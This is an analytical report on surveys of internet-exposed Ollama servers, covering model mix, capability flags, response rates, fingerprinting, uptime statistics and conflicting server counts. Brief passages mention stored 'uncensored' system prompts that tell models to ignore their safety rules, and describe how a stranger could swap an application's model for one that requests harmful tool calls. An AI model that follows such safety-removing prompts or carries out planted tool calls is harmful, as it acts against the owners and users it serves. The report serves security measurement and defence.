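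The 19% share of 16-bit formats probably includes embedding models, so it doesn't measure how many large models ran at full precision. Popular embedding models such as nomic-embed-text are small enough that Ollama's library supplies them as 16-bit files by default, and Cornelißen reports that 28% of the servers in the Rapid7 scan had embedding models. Separating the 16-bit entries by size would show how many are large language models.

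Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, on 26% of hosts, with the 1–3 and 4–7 billion groups close behind. Moving one boundary could change which group comes first, because Llama 3.1 8B is at the very bottom of the 8–14 billion group, and Qwen2.5 7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, falls between two groups.

### Newer data

The SentinelLABS data end in 2025, and the most common models may have changed since. insecurestack's sample of 254 EU hosts from April 2026 is newer but much smaller. Its three most common models were llama3.2:3b, smollm2:135m and glm-4.7-flash:latest. insecurestack doesn't report their shares, so the gaps between first, second and third place could be only a few hosts. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error for a share near 50% would be about six percentage points.

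The first two models date from 2024 and have the Llama architecture, so they fit the earlier ranking. GLM-4.7-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in January 2026, after the SentinelLABS scans had ended. Installed models stay in the list until someone deletes them, so the list reflects past choices as well as current ones. Counting only entries modified in the last month would better reflect recent installations, though it would also include updates and downloads by strangers.

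The second-place model, smollm2:135m, is a surprise because it has only 135 million parameters and is far less capable than the other two. Its small size makes it convenient for testing whether a server accepts downloads, and lets a decoy give real answers with little compute. Some owners do use tiny models, but this result should be checked on servers without traces before anyone treats it as evidence of popularity.

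insecurestack also found 17 instances with the MXFP4 format and 13 with FP8_E4M3, and concluded that these needed NVIDIA's Blackwell and H100 or H200 data-centre chips. The labels don't establish this. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in MXFP4, and the smaller one runs on ordinary computers with enough memory, because the software converts the numbers as it works. Cloud entries can also carry the format of the remote model. Some of the 30 instances may therefore be home computers, or small rented servers listing a model that runs in Ollama's data centre.

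## What capability flags and test prompts show

When a scanner asks an Ollama server for a model's details, the reply includes capability flags such as "tools", "vision" and "thinking". The "tools" flag describes the model and how someone packaged it, and is the same whether or not the server's owner has connected any tools. SentinelLABS found this flag on over 48% of the hosts it observed. It concluded that these hosts can execute code, access APIs and interact with external systems, but Ollama's documentation and source code don't support this conclusion.

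### How Ollama assigns the flags

Ollama's *Show model details* describes the capability flags as a "List of supported features". Each list covers a single model, and the server's reply has no field for connected tools.

| Flag | What Ollama checks | Share of SentinelLABS hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tools | Whether the template or parser handles tool calls | 48% |
| vision | Whether the model has a component for processing images | 22% |
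| thinking | Whether the template or parser separates reasoning from the answer | 26% |

For most models, the "tools" and "thinking" flags come from the model's template. For some newer models, they come from a built-in parser, the code that interprets the model's output, according to a developer's note published with Ollama's *qwen3coder test*. The "audio" flag, which Ollama added in April 2026, appears when the model file's metadata records audio layers, and the "vision" flag works in much the same way.

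A flag based on the template can fail to match the model's abilities. In *ToolACE-8B-Q8_0-GGUF does not support tools*, stueng reported that Ollama refused to use tools with a model that had been trained for tool use but whose template didn't mention tool calls. FoolDev, in *Modelfile*, enabled tool calling for a 27-billion-parameter model by editing only the template. Copies of the same weights can also have different templates. *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, describes converted copies of a Gemma model whose bare template had no place for tools, although Ollama's own copy was fine.

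The flags also depend on the version of Ollama. The function that lists a model's capabilities first appeared in version 0.6.4 (pkg.go.dev, *server*, 2026). Version 0.7.0, from May 2025, had no "thinking" flag (pkg.go.dev, *model*, 2025), and Ollama added thinking support two weeks later (Ollama, 2025). The SentinelLABS scans had begun by March 2025, so hosts that disappeared before the thinking update couldn't have reported that flag. The 26% is therefore probably too low as a share of hosts with thinking models.

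### What happens in a tool call

Ollama's test code for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, includes an example with a weather function:

1. An application sends Ollama the user's question and a description of a function called get_weather.
2. Ollama writes both into the prompt.
3. The model outputs the function's name and a setting for it, Fahrenheit.
4. Ollama converts this text into structured data and returns it to the application.
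5. The application runs the function and sends back the result: 68 degrees and partly cloudy.
6. The model uses the result to write its answer.

The function runs only in step 5, in the application, which may be on a different machine from Ollama. A stranger who sends requests straight to an exposed server has to supply the tools, which run on the stranger's own computer. Ollama has since added web search through its cloud service, but this doesn't give access to the owner's files or programs.

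The flag mainly helps applications avoid errors. Yadav's *language_models* changed the code editor Zed to offer its tools only to models that support them, because Ollama rejected requests that included tools for any other model.

### The SentinelLABS reading

The 48% is best read as the share of hosts with at least one model packaged for tool use. Ollama labels many popular models "tools" in its public library before anyone installs them, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which belong to the two most common families in the SentinelLABS data. A host where someone installed llama3.1:8b to summarise emails, and never connected it to anything, would count towards the 48%. It would also count towards the 38% of hosts on which SentinelLABS found the exact combination of "completion" and "tools", which it took to mean that a host can execute functions.

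The figures for "vision" and "thinking" are easier to defend because a model reads images and reasons at length by itself. SentinelLABS also warns about combinations, such as a thinking model that plans a series of tool calls, but its percentages don't show how common these are. If 48% of hosts have "tools" and 26% have "thinking", anywhere from none to 26% of hosts could have both. Even when a host has both flags, they might belong to different models.

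SentinelLABS also warns that attackers could combine vision and tools on a home connection to make malicious traffic seem to come from an ordinary household. This would require an application in the household to run the tool. Strangers can make an exposed Ollama server contact an outside address by requesting a model download, but this works whatever capability flags its models have.

Applications that the owner may have connected to the server are a stronger reason for concern. Some owners expose a server so that an application elsewhere can use it, and some of those applications run tools. SentinelLABS found hosts with both a chat model and an embedding model, which is consistent with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, an application searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so a prompt sent directly to Ollama would normally bypass the documents.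 SentinelLABS warns that a stranger could ask such a system which API keys appear in the company's code, but this would normally require the application itself to be exposed too.

An exposed Ollama server could still put a private application that uses it at risk. A stranger who can create and copy models could replace the application's model with one that requests harmful tool calls, and the application might then run those calls with the owner's permissions. This is probably the strongest reason to worry about tools on exposed servers. But the number of servers at risk depends on how many owners have connected such applications, which the flag doesn't measure.

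### Evidence of real tool access

Real evidence of what a visitor could make a system do has to come from the software that runs its tools. Flowise, a program for building AI agents, runs tools itself, so a visible workflow is good evidence of this. *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* (Marr, 2026), an investigation by the security company Intruder, found that 92 of more than 2,650 Flowise instances on the internet exposed their workflows and integrations. One setup had tools for writing files and running code. Another exposed a list of stored credentials, though not their values.

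For an Ollama server, a measurer could look for an agent program at the same address and check whether the agent's settings name that server. Finding both programs at one address would only suggest that they are connected. A model's description of its tools is even weaker evidence. Marr got a reply from one server saying that it was "integrated with our cloud management systems", but anyone can put that in a system prompt.

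A direct test would be to ask the model to fetch a unique web address that the measurer controls and see whether a request arrives. That would make a stranger's system contact another machine, so the test should be limited to servers whose owners have agreed.

### Model size as a hint of hardware

Censys published the sizes of the models that were running on the servers in its September 2025 study. Combining some of its categories gives:

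| Size of running model | Share of running models |
| --- | --- |
| Under 500 MB | 14.0% |
| 500 MB to 2 GB | 22.1% |
| 2 to 5 GB | 39.7% |
| 5 to 10 GB | 11.7% |
| 10 to 50 GB | 11.4% |
| Over 50 GB | 1.2% |

Ollama can keep part or all of a model in the computer's main memory instead of the graphics processor's (GPU's), so the size of a running model is only a lower limit on the two kinds of memory combined. Censys, however, says a GPU would need at least that much memory. Ollama's list of loaded models has a separate field for the amount in GPU memory, which would be a better guide to the GPU's capacity, but Censys doesn't report it.

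A small model doesn't imply a small machine, since an owner with an expensive GPU may still run a 2-gigabyte model. A very large model doesn't prove that a setup is "heavily funded", though Censys suggests it might be. The full DeepSeek R1 takes about 400 gigabytes in Ollama's 4-bit version, and hobbyists have run it slowly from ordinary server memory without a GPU. The models under 500 megabytes probably include many embedding models, along with tiny models such as smollm2:135m. These figures leave out servers that had no model in memory at the time.

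### Stored system prompts

SentinelLABS found standardised "uncensored" prompts, which tell the model to ignore its safety rules, on at least 201 of the 175,108 hosts it studied (0.11%). It calls this number a lower bound because it could see only the prompts that servers returned.

An application can send its own system prompt with each request, and Ollama uses it in place of the stored one, so a scan would never see it. A count based on stored prompts also misses models that someone has retrained to refuse less often, because they don't need a special prompt.

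However, a stored prompt may not reflect the owner's intent, because the person who packaged the model can include a system prompt that someone who downloads it may never read. SentinelLABS takes the standardised wording as evidence of a repeatable pattern rather than isolated experiments, but the wording would also be identical if 201 people had downloaded the same package. Comparing the models' digests would help distinguish these explanations. The count could also include decoys, so 201 is a firm lower bound only if the hosts are genuine.

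### How many servers answer a prompt

| | Censys | Marr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the servers came from | Scans of all ports | Hostnames that suggest AI software |
| Servers prompted | About 10,600, after removing suspected decoys | More than 5,000 that listed a model |
| Prompt | Two questions to every listed model | "Hello" |
| Servers that answered | 1,569 (15%) | 1,652 (31%) |

The 1,652 Ollama servers that returned text were 31% of the more than 5,200 exposed ones. Marr describes them as the servers without authentication, but most of the silent servers were probably open too. The servers the team prompted had already listed a model, and Ollama provides that list without a login.

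Cisco had found only 18% in September 2025, but the two samples are too different to support Marr's claim that the problem is growing. Cisco searched Shodan for servers on the default port, while Intruder started from names such as ai.* and llm.* in public certificate records. Someone who has given a server a name may be more likely to keep it working. Restricting the test to servers that listed a model would also raise the percentage.

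Of the servers in the Censys test, 1,122 answered both questions, 371 answered only the one about their prompt, and 76 answered only the one about their purpose. These figures give a rough estimate of how many working servers failed to answer by chance. Among the 1,198 that answered the purpose question, 1,122 (93.7%) also answered the prompt question. If the two results were independent, the number of servers able to answer would be

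(1,122 + 371) ÷ 0.937 ≈ 1,594,

only 25 more than Censys found. But the results probably weren't independent, since a server too slow for one question would often be too slow for the other. Chance failures therefore explain few of the roughly 9,000 silent servers, while slow loading and other lasting problems could explain many more.

### Why a server may not answer

A server may need several minutes to load a large model, especially without a GPU. The documentation for OpenClaw, an AI agent program, sets a 300-second timeout in its example for a local vision model and warns that such models can crash on limited hardware. Neither Censys nor Marr says how long they waited.

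Error messages can rule out some explanations. The codes below come mainly from Ollama's list.

| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| No reply | Slow loading, a blocked scanner, lost packets or a server that has gone offline |
| 404 | The listed model isn't there |
| 429 or "server busy" | Too many requests |
| 500 | An internal failure, such as running out of memory |
| 502 | Ollama couldn't reach a cloud model |

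A decoy may return a copied model list and then fail to answer a prompt, or it may send the same text whatever the prompt. An embedding model can't answer a chat prompt, and a marker that a stranger added to the list may not correspond to a working model. Censys recorded whether each attempt ended in a reply or an error but published no breakdown of the errors. Excluding decoys, the number of servers that answer is therefore a lower bound on the number that can generate text.

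The replies also suggest that servers list more models than actually work. Servers that answered the Censys test prompt did so with an average of 1.34 models, while servers in the SentinelLABS data for the same month listed an average of four. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What models say about themselves

A model cannot reliably look up its own name. When asked, it generates an answer from its training and the prompt, so a small model whose system prompt calls it Claude will often output that name.

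Censys published one reply that contains a supposed system prompt for ChatGPT "based on the GPT‑4 architecture", with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and the current date. The cutoff and date lines match the standard prompt for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so the reply probably came from gpt-oss and the reference to GPT-4 was probably made up. Another model, in place of its prompt, output a question about choosing a career that nobody had asked in that exchange.

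The most common model name in the replies was DeepSeek-R1, at 9% of the total. Even if accurate, that name doesn't identify the weights, because it also covers the smaller Qwen and Llama versions mentioned earlier.

Marr reports that 518 models on the servers were "wrapping" frontier models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but doesn't explain how the team identified them. The remote-host field described earlier would be better evidence than names and self-descriptions, which wouldn't be enough.

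### Behavioural fingerprints

A measurer can test a model's identity by comparing its behaviour with that of a known model, rather than by asking the model what it is. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, Stability Monitor, in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It sends each prompt in a fixed set many times and keeps only the first token (a word or part of a word) of every answer. It then converts each token to a vector, a list of numbers, to measure how far apart two answers are.

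For each prompt, the system compares the two sets of answers using the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within set X) − (average distance within set Y).

Suppose a known model starts its answer with "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, while the server's model is split evenly. If the two words are one unit apart, the average distance is 0.50 between the two models' answers, 0.42 within the known model's answers and 0.50 within the server's. The result is 2 × 0.50 − 0.42 − 0.50 = 0.08, whereas two identical distributions would give zero.

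The system adds up these distances across all prompts. To test whether the total could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two sets and recalculates the total. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a total at least as large as the original.

Leshin and colleagues tested the method on a server they ran themselves. It detected changes of model family, version, inference software and quantization at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 (temperature controls how random the output is). The method raised no false alarms, although the paper describes only a handful of changes.

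This sensitivity makes the method harder to use in a census. Two servers with the same model could have different fingerprints because one uses a different quantization or system prompt. In November 2025, one commercial provider's copy of Kimi K2 triggered a change alert at nearly every fingerprint, while the copy run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. A researcher would therefore need reference fingerprints for many versions of each model and would look for the nearest match, not an exact one. Leshin and colleagues did something similar when they identified which of several known providers was serving a model. With Ollama, the researcher can also set the temperature and replace the stored system prompt and template in each request, which removes some of these differences.

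The bigger obstacle is cost. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests and typically about ten minutes. One model on each of the 10,600 Censys servers would require

10,600 × 800 = 8.48 million requests,

and about 74 days of computing time on strangers' machines at ten minutes each. Even a random sample of 384 servers would take 307,200 requests. The decoys that Vectoral ran received an average of about 63 test prompts and other uses of the model per day, so one fingerprint would equal nearly 13 days of that traffic. Thinking models could cost far more, because the system discards their reasoning and uses the first token of the answer that follows.

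Newer versions of Ollama might reduce the number of requests because they can return the probabilities of up to 20 possible tokens at each position, so one request could replace many repeated samples of the same prompt. The reduction is hard to estimate because Leshin and colleagues don't say how many prompts make up their 800 requests. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on exposed servers.

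Digests identify most standard packages without any prompts, so fingerprinting makes more sense for a few unidentified models that matter to a study's conclusions. Because fingerprinting takes 800 requests per model, researchers should get the owner's permission first.

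## Measuring uptime from repeated scans

A single scan can't distinguish a server that runs all year from one that someone switched on for an afternoon. Repeated scans can, at least roughly. Observed uptime is the share of scans in a stated period in which a host answered as a model server:

observed uptime = scans answered ÷ scans in the period.

An answer here means a valid reply from the model server, such as its model list. A ping reply isn't enough, because it only shows that something at the address responds. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (Argon, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2010) points out that the reply may come from the customer's router or the internet provider's equipment.

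### Choosing the period

Suppose a study scans every day for 100 days. One host first answers on day 31, answers every scan for 20 days, and then does not answer again.

| Period | Scans in the period | Observed uptime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First to last sighting (the observed life) | 20 | 100% |
| First sighting to the end of the study | 70 | 29% |
| Whole study | 100 | 20% |

The 100% figure measures how steady the server was while it lasted. The 29% figure is the relevant one for judging whether a newly found server will still be there later, and the 20% figure measures the server's presence over the whole study. An uptime figure given without its period could mean any of these three things.

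Uptime over the observed life is also biased upwards, because that period begins and ends with a successful scan by definition. A host that answered only once scores 100%. If a host answered k of the n scans in its observed life, leaving out the two end points gives a fairer estimate:

(k − 2) ÷ (n − 2).

A host that answered 6 of 10 scans then scores 4 ÷ 8, or 50%, instead of 60%. The formula needs at least three scans, so it gives no estimate for a host with a single sighting.

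### Missed probes

Some probes fail even though the server is running. If they fail by chance, then

observed uptime = true uptime × (1 − share of probes that fail).

If 5% of probes to running servers fail, an observed uptime of 87% means a true uptime of 0.87 ÷ 0.95, or about 92%. A 5% failure rate is realistic for a simple scan, since a single probe from one location missed 4.5% of web hosts in the scans by Wan and colleagues. However, some of those hosts were blocking the scanner, and a host that always blocks it never enters the data, so it doesn't lower the average uptime.

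Random scan failures distort measurements of continuous uptime much more than measurements of average uptime. If 5% of scans fail at random, a server that never goes down has only a 0.6% chance of answering 100 daily scans in a row (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). A scan fails every 20 days on average, so treating each failure as a shutdown would make a permanent server appear to run for less than three weeks at a time, on average.

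Something similar may have happened in research on home internet addresses. *DynamIPs* (Padmanabhan, Rula and colleagues, 2020) compared its results with an earlier study that pinged providers' entire address ranges. The pings suggested that Deutsche Telekom customers got a new address every 10 hours on average and BT customers every 20 hours. Measurement devices in customers' homes showed that Deutsche Telekom commonly changed addresses every 24 hours and BT often did so every two weeks. Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect that pinging underestimates how long addresses last.

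The usual remedy is to ignore short gaps. Argon and colleagues tracked programs that normally reported every 30 to 60 minutes, and counted one as offline only after three hours without a report. When one Censys location gets no answer, Censys retries from its other locations over the next 24 hours, according to Durumeric and colleagues.

Ignoring gaps can overstate uptime. Censys keeps services in its index for up to 72 hours after they stop responding, so a server that runs one day in every three could stay listed continuously. A researcher who counted the days it was listed would get an uptime of 100% instead of 33%. Censys also records when it last detected each service, and using that date avoids the error.

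Censys keeps checking a service's old address for 60 days after removing the service. It will quickly detect a server that comes back at the same address, but it won't find one that comes back at a new address until a discovery scan reaches it. Home servers change addresses more often, so their records will tend to have longer gaps.

### Time between scans

An outage shorter than the time between scans often goes unnoticed. With daily scans at random times, a two-hour outage has a 1 in 12 chance of coinciding with a scan. If it does, the server is missing from the record for about two days, from the previous day's scan to the next day's. Over many scans these errors cancel out in the average uptime, but the data will show too few outages, and those it shows will look too long.

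The same calculation applies to short-lived servers. A server exposed for three hours has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in a daily scan.

Scanning at the same time each day creates a bias that more days of scanning won't remove. A home computer that runs from 6 p.m. to 11 p.m. would appear to have 100% uptime if the scan always came at 8 p.m. and 0% if it always came at 3 a.m. A worldwide scan at a fixed hour reaches some countries in the evening and others in the middle of the night, so it could make home servers in one country look more reliable than those in another. Censys spreads its scanning evenly over time, partly for this reason.

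### Servers that outlast the study

A server already running at the first scan has an unknown start date, and one that answers the last scan has an unknown end date. Statisticians call such records censored. Excluding them would remove many of the longest-lived servers.

Research on IP addresses shows how many records can be excluded when a duration is measured only if both its start and end are observed. *Reasons Dynamic Addresses Change* (Padmanabhan, Dhamdhere and colleagues, 2016) used a year of records from 10,977 RIPE Atlas probes, small measurement devices that volunteers connect to their home or office networks. It had to exclude 3,073 probes (28%) from its measurements of how long addresses lasted because their addresses never changed during the year.

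One remedy is to count only runs that begin in the first half of the study, so that each can be followed for at least half the study. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) used this method on a peer-to-peer file storage network and found that 87.6% of 467,134 sessions lasted less than eight hours.

A survival curve uses more of the data. It shows the share of servers still running at each age, and the standard way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier method:

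S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of servers under observation at the start of each interval up to age t, and d is the number that vanish during it. Suppose 100 servers appear during a study and 20 vanish within 30 days. The study ends before it can follow another 30 any further, because they appeared only a month before the last scan. Of the remaining 50, 10 vanish in the next 30 days. The estimated share that survives for 60 days is

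(80 ÷ 100) × (40 ÷ 50) = 64%.

Counting the 30 late arrivals as survivors would give a survival rate of 70%, and leaving them out would give 57%. Servers already running when the study began need separate treatment, because their ages are unknown and most short-lived servers from before the study had already shut down. The simplest approach is to include only servers that first appear after a few weeks of scanning in the survival curve.

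The researcher also has to decide what counts as vanishing. *StarLoc* (2026) followed 18,934 blocks of addresses in part of Starlink's satellite internet network for a year. At the end, 77.8% were active, but only 64.4% had also appeared in all eight snapshots in between. Counting a block as gone after its first missed snapshot would therefore produce a lower survival curve than allowing blocks to return.

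### One machine, many addresses

These methods all follow an address, but the machine behind it can move. Suppose a home server runs continuously for 100 days and its provider changes its address every 10 days. The scans record ten hosts, each with 10% uptime over the study. Over its observed life each host scores 100%, which is correct for the machine, but the count is still ten times too high. In general,

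hosts recorded ≈ machines × length of study ÷ time at each address.

Ten days is a plausible lifetime for an address. *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?* (2021) cites a study of web users in which an address lasted 9.3 days on average. In Stratigery's *How often does my home's IP address change?*, a blogger logged the address of a home connection every hour from December 2022 to May 2025 and counted 110 different addresses, about one every eight days. At that rate, a server on this connection would appear as about 35 hosts in the 293-day SentinelLABS study.

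But providers differ greatly. The 2015 figures below come from the RIPE Atlas probes, and the 2020 figures from a large content delivery network, a company that serves websites from machines around the world.

| Connections | Time at one address |
| --- | --- |
| Deutsche Telekom (Germany), 2015 | 24 hours, for 76% of the time observed |
| Orange (France), 2015 | One week, for 55% of the time observed |
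| BT (UK), 2015 | Two weeks, for 13% of the time observed |
| North America, 2015 | Over 50 days, for more than half of the time observed |
| Fixed lines worldwide, 2020 | Median of 61 days |
| Mobile networks worldwide, 2020 | One day or less in most cases |

The 2015 figures exclude probes whose address never changed, so they overstate how often a typical connection changes address. They may also be out of date, since Padmanabhan and colleagues found in 2020 that addresses were lasting longer, including at Deutsche Telekom and Orange. The 61 days is the median time that an IPv4 address range and an IPv6 address range stayed paired. A pair ends when either range changes, so the IPv4 addresses may last longer.

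The average also depends on how a study weights these times. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of two home routers, one that changes address daily and one that does so every 30 days. Over a year they produce 365 short periods and 12 long ones, so the average period is under two days. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore weight each period by its length. A count of hosts has no such weighting, so if both routers had an exposed server behind them, the one that changes address daily would account for 97% of the hosts in a year of daily scans.

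Switching a machine off makes an address change more likely. Argon and colleagues followed 1,804 machines for two months, tracking them by a software identifier instead of by address. Almost 65% kept one address throughout. Among the rest, the chance of returning with a new address was 49% after three hours offline and over 80% after a day. If a server with a changing address is turned off every night, scans could record it as a series of short-lived hosts, each with 100% uptime over its observed life. The RIPE Atlas probes were less affected, and only about 15% of those with changing addresses could expect a new one after each outage.

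Cloud addresses are usually more stable while a server is running. *Domain Name Encryption Is Not Enough* (2021) found that almost 80% of the main website domains it tracked still had the same addresses after two months. But an established website is probably more stable than someone's test of a language model, and a customer who stops and restarts a rented machine may get a different address.

The old address soon goes to someone else. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon picks free addresses almost at random and waits only 30 minutes before reusing one. Penn State reports that its researchers started more than 3 million cloud servers over 101 days and received 1.5 million different addresses, so each address came up about twice on average.

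This reuse could make two machines look like one host, but only if both customers expose a model server. That should be rare, because few cloud customers do. Address changes are therefore much more likely to split one machine into several hosts than to merge several machines into one.

### Linking a machine across addresses

Some networks give each participant an identity that doesn't depend on its address. The anonymity network I2P does this, so *An Empirical Study of the I2P Anonymity Network and its Censorship Resistance* (2018) could show that 55% of participants with known addresses used at least two addresses over three months. Ollama's model list has no such identifier, but it does include each model's digest and modification time.

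Model digests alone can't identify a server across scans, because thousands of servers may hold the same standard package. The exact modification times are far more distinctive. If a host with three models stops answering on Monday, and on Tuesday a new address on the same provider's network lists the same three digests with identical modification times, it is almost certainly the same machine or a copy of it.

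To separate moves from copies, a researcher can check whether the two addresses ever respond in the same scan. If they do, the second address belongs to a copy or is an extra address for the same machine. Requiring both addresses to be on the same provider's network would prevent some false links but miss some real moves, though almost 85% of the machines with changing addresses that Argon and colleagues followed stayed within one network. Searching only nearby addresses would miss far more, because almost half of the address changes in the RIPE Atlas data were to a separately routed block of addresses.

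The link between a server's old and new addresses survives if the owner adds or deletes a model, as long as one old entry remains unchanged. It fails if the model list is empty or the owner reinstalls every model. Servers that keep their addresses can show how often this happens. If the whole list changes on 5% of them within a month, the method will probably miss about 5% of moves over the same period. The method won't work for vLLM or llama.cpp, whose lists give no modification times.

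The markers that strangers leave on servers could provide an independent check, because a marker that contains the server's IP address may still show which address the server had when the marker was created.

No published study of model servers seems to have linked machines in this way, and privacy is a good reason to hesitate. One large European provider told Padmanabhan and colleagues that it changes customers' addresses every 24 hours for privacy reasons. Linking the addresses would undo that protection for people who never agreed to be studied. It could also show when a laptop moves between home and work. *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?* notes that the set of addresses a person uses over time can be distinctive enough to identify them.

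A researcher could reduce the risk by linking only a random sample of hosts, which would be enough to estimate the average number of addresses per machine. They could also replace each digest and time with a keyed hash, which nobody can recompute without a secret key, and destroy the key when the study ends. The published results need only include the number of addresses per machine.

### Why a snapshot favours long-lived servers

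A server that runs for 200 days has 200 chances to appear in a one-day snapshot, while a server that runs for one day has only one. Suppose that 100 servers that last a day and one server that lasts 200 days start up every day. Once the numbers settle, a snapshot finds

100 × 1 + 1 × 200 = 300 servers.

Two thirds of them are long-lived, although long-lived servers make up only 1% of those that people start. The average total lifetime of the servers in the snapshot is

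(100 × 1 + 200 × 200) ÷ 300 ≈ 134 days,

whereas the average server that someone starts lasts about three days.

The snapshot shows what a visitor would find today, but it would be misleading as evidence of how long people leave new servers exposed. A cumulative count gives a server that was up for one day the same weight as one that was up for 200 days, so the two kinds of count can't be compared without conversion.

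### The SentinelLABS results

The longest published record of exposed Ollama servers comes from SentinelLABS and Censys, who collected 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts over 293 days. The average was 41 observations per host, but few hosts were close to it. The middle row of the table was calculated from the other figures by subtraction.

| Observations of the host | Share of hosts | Number of hosts | Share of observations | Average per host |
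| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36% | 63,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 to 100 | 51% | 89,300 | 23% | 19 |
| More than 100 | 13% | 22,800 | 76% | 241 |

SentinelLABS describes a "persistent core" of 23,000 hosts, apparently the bottom row, and a large number of transient ones. It doesn't state how often it scanned or whether a host could produce several observations in a day, so these numbers don't convert directly into uptime. If each host produced at most one observation a day, the average core host answered on 241 of 293 days (82%), and the average host overall answered on 14% of days. If scans were more frequent, both percentages would be lower.

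SentinelLABS also calls the population bimodal, meaning that hosts cluster into two separate groups, but the published figures don't establish this. About half of all hosts fall between the two extremes, and a smooth distribution with many short records and a few long ones could produce the same percentages. A histogram of observations per host would show whether there are two groups.

Address changes could explain part of the transient layer. SentinelLABS doesn't describe linking machines across addresses. If it scanned daily, 215 machines that ran continuously and got a new address every day would produce all 63,000 single sightings (63,000 ÷ 293 days ≈ 215). Most connections keep their addresses much longer, but The Hacker News lists Germany among the countries with the most hosts, and several large German providers have changed addresses daily. Other single sightings could be tests or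 decoys that were online briefly, or servers that appeared on the last day of the study.

Address changes also affect which hosts can be in the core. With daily scans, a host must keep one address for more than 100 days to get more than 100 observations. A home server whose provider changes its address every week can't qualify, even if it never goes down. SentinelLABS reports that the hosts as a whole look residential, while the always-on ones behave more like cloud services. Address changes would produce that pattern even if home servers were as reliable as rented ones, so they may explain part of the difference in persistence.

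SentinelLABS has one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on following addresses. Home and telecom hosts were less likely than servers from small hosting companies to have a model running when scanned. SentinelLABS takes this to suggest that the home and telecom hosts operate intermittently. But an idle Ollama server soon unloads its model, so a home server that is always on but rarely used would give the same result.

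### The 87% figure

The 87% average uptime in the SentinelLABS study applies to about 5,000 hosts, or 3% of the total. SentinelLABS chose these hosts because they combined high capability with high availability, so the figure doesn't describe the 23,000-host core or the full set of 175,108 hosts.

Averaging the uptime of hosts selected for high uptime is circular, because the selection rule largely determines the result. SentinelLABS doesn't give its rule. If it had selected hosts with at least 75% uptime, and their uptimes were spread evenly between 75% and 100%, the average would have been 87.5% regardless of how the other hosts behaved.

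Selecting servers because they answered most scans can also overstate their uptime, since some were just lucky. Suppose 23,000 servers each have a 75% chance of answering any scan, and a researcher keeps those that answered at least 17 of 20. About 5,200 servers would qualify, with an average uptime of 88% in those scans. In the next 20 scans, the same servers would average 75%. Luck matters less over 293 days, but an outage can last for weeks, so daily scans of one server provide much less evidence than the same number of independent scans would.

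The full distribution of uptime would be more informative than any average. If every server is up half the time, average uptime is 50%. The average is the same if half the servers are up 95% of the time and the rest 5%, but only in this second case are there servers that a stranger could rely on. Plotting home and cloud networks separately would show where the reliable servers are, although address changes would limit the comparison.

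SentinelLABS could measure how long new hosts stay exposed by drawing a survival curve for the hosts that first appeared in each month. Comparing the curves would also show whether people were closing their servers sooner by the end of 2025.

An average for the most available hosts is still useful if the selection and the measurement use different scans. SentinelLABS could select hosts from the first 146 days of its data and measure how often they answered in the remaining 147. The result might be close to 87%, since many of these hosts are probably rented servers that run continuously, but chance results in the scans used to select the hosts would no longer inflate it.

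## Why published server counts differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from Cisco's 1,139 to about 300,000 in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). Cyera, a data security company, gave its figure when it announced a flaw in Ollama. Most of the counts in between don't contradict each other, because they measure different things over different periods.

| Source | Data from | How it found servers | What it counted | Decoy filter | Count |
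| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA index, any port | Index entries | None described | 155,423 |
| Hou and colleagues | Probe of those entries | FOFA index, any port | Services that answered | Probably dropped template replies | 22,831 |
| Cisco | By September 2025 | Shodan index, port 11434 | Index entries | None described | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Own scans, all ports | Hosts on one day | None | 21,100 |
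| Censys | September 2025 | Own scans, all ports | Hosts or services on one day | Dropped hosts with over 45 services | About 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days in 2025 | Censys scans | Different hosts over the whole period | None described | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Own continuous scan | "Instances", period not stated | None described | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan index, any port | Index entries | None described | Over 25,000 |
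| Cyera | May 2026 | Not stated | "Servers", period not stated | Not stated | About 300,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Own scan | Open servers on one day | Unclear | 7,675 |

Cisco must have run its search by 3 September 2025, because Tailscale's blog post about the study, *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025), is from that date.

### Index entries and live servers

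Hou and colleagues counted 155,423 entries, about seven times Censys's 21,100, but the 22,831 entries that responded are within 10% of the Censys figure. These two similar figures are less comparable than they look, because one host can run several services and the FOFA data are five months older than Censys's.

insecurestack's 25,000 needs a similar correction. In the comparison of scan engines by Durumeric and colleagues, 68% of Shodan's entries were still live, which would leave about 17,000. That percentage covers services of every kind, so the figure for Ollama could easily be a few thousand higher or lower.

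Cisco's count of 1,139 is harder to explain. Censys found 18 times as many hosts in the same month or soon after, and nine times as many after removing suspected decoys. Cisco searched only the default port, but Censys found more than half of Ollama servers on that port, so searching other ports would at most have doubled Cisco's count.

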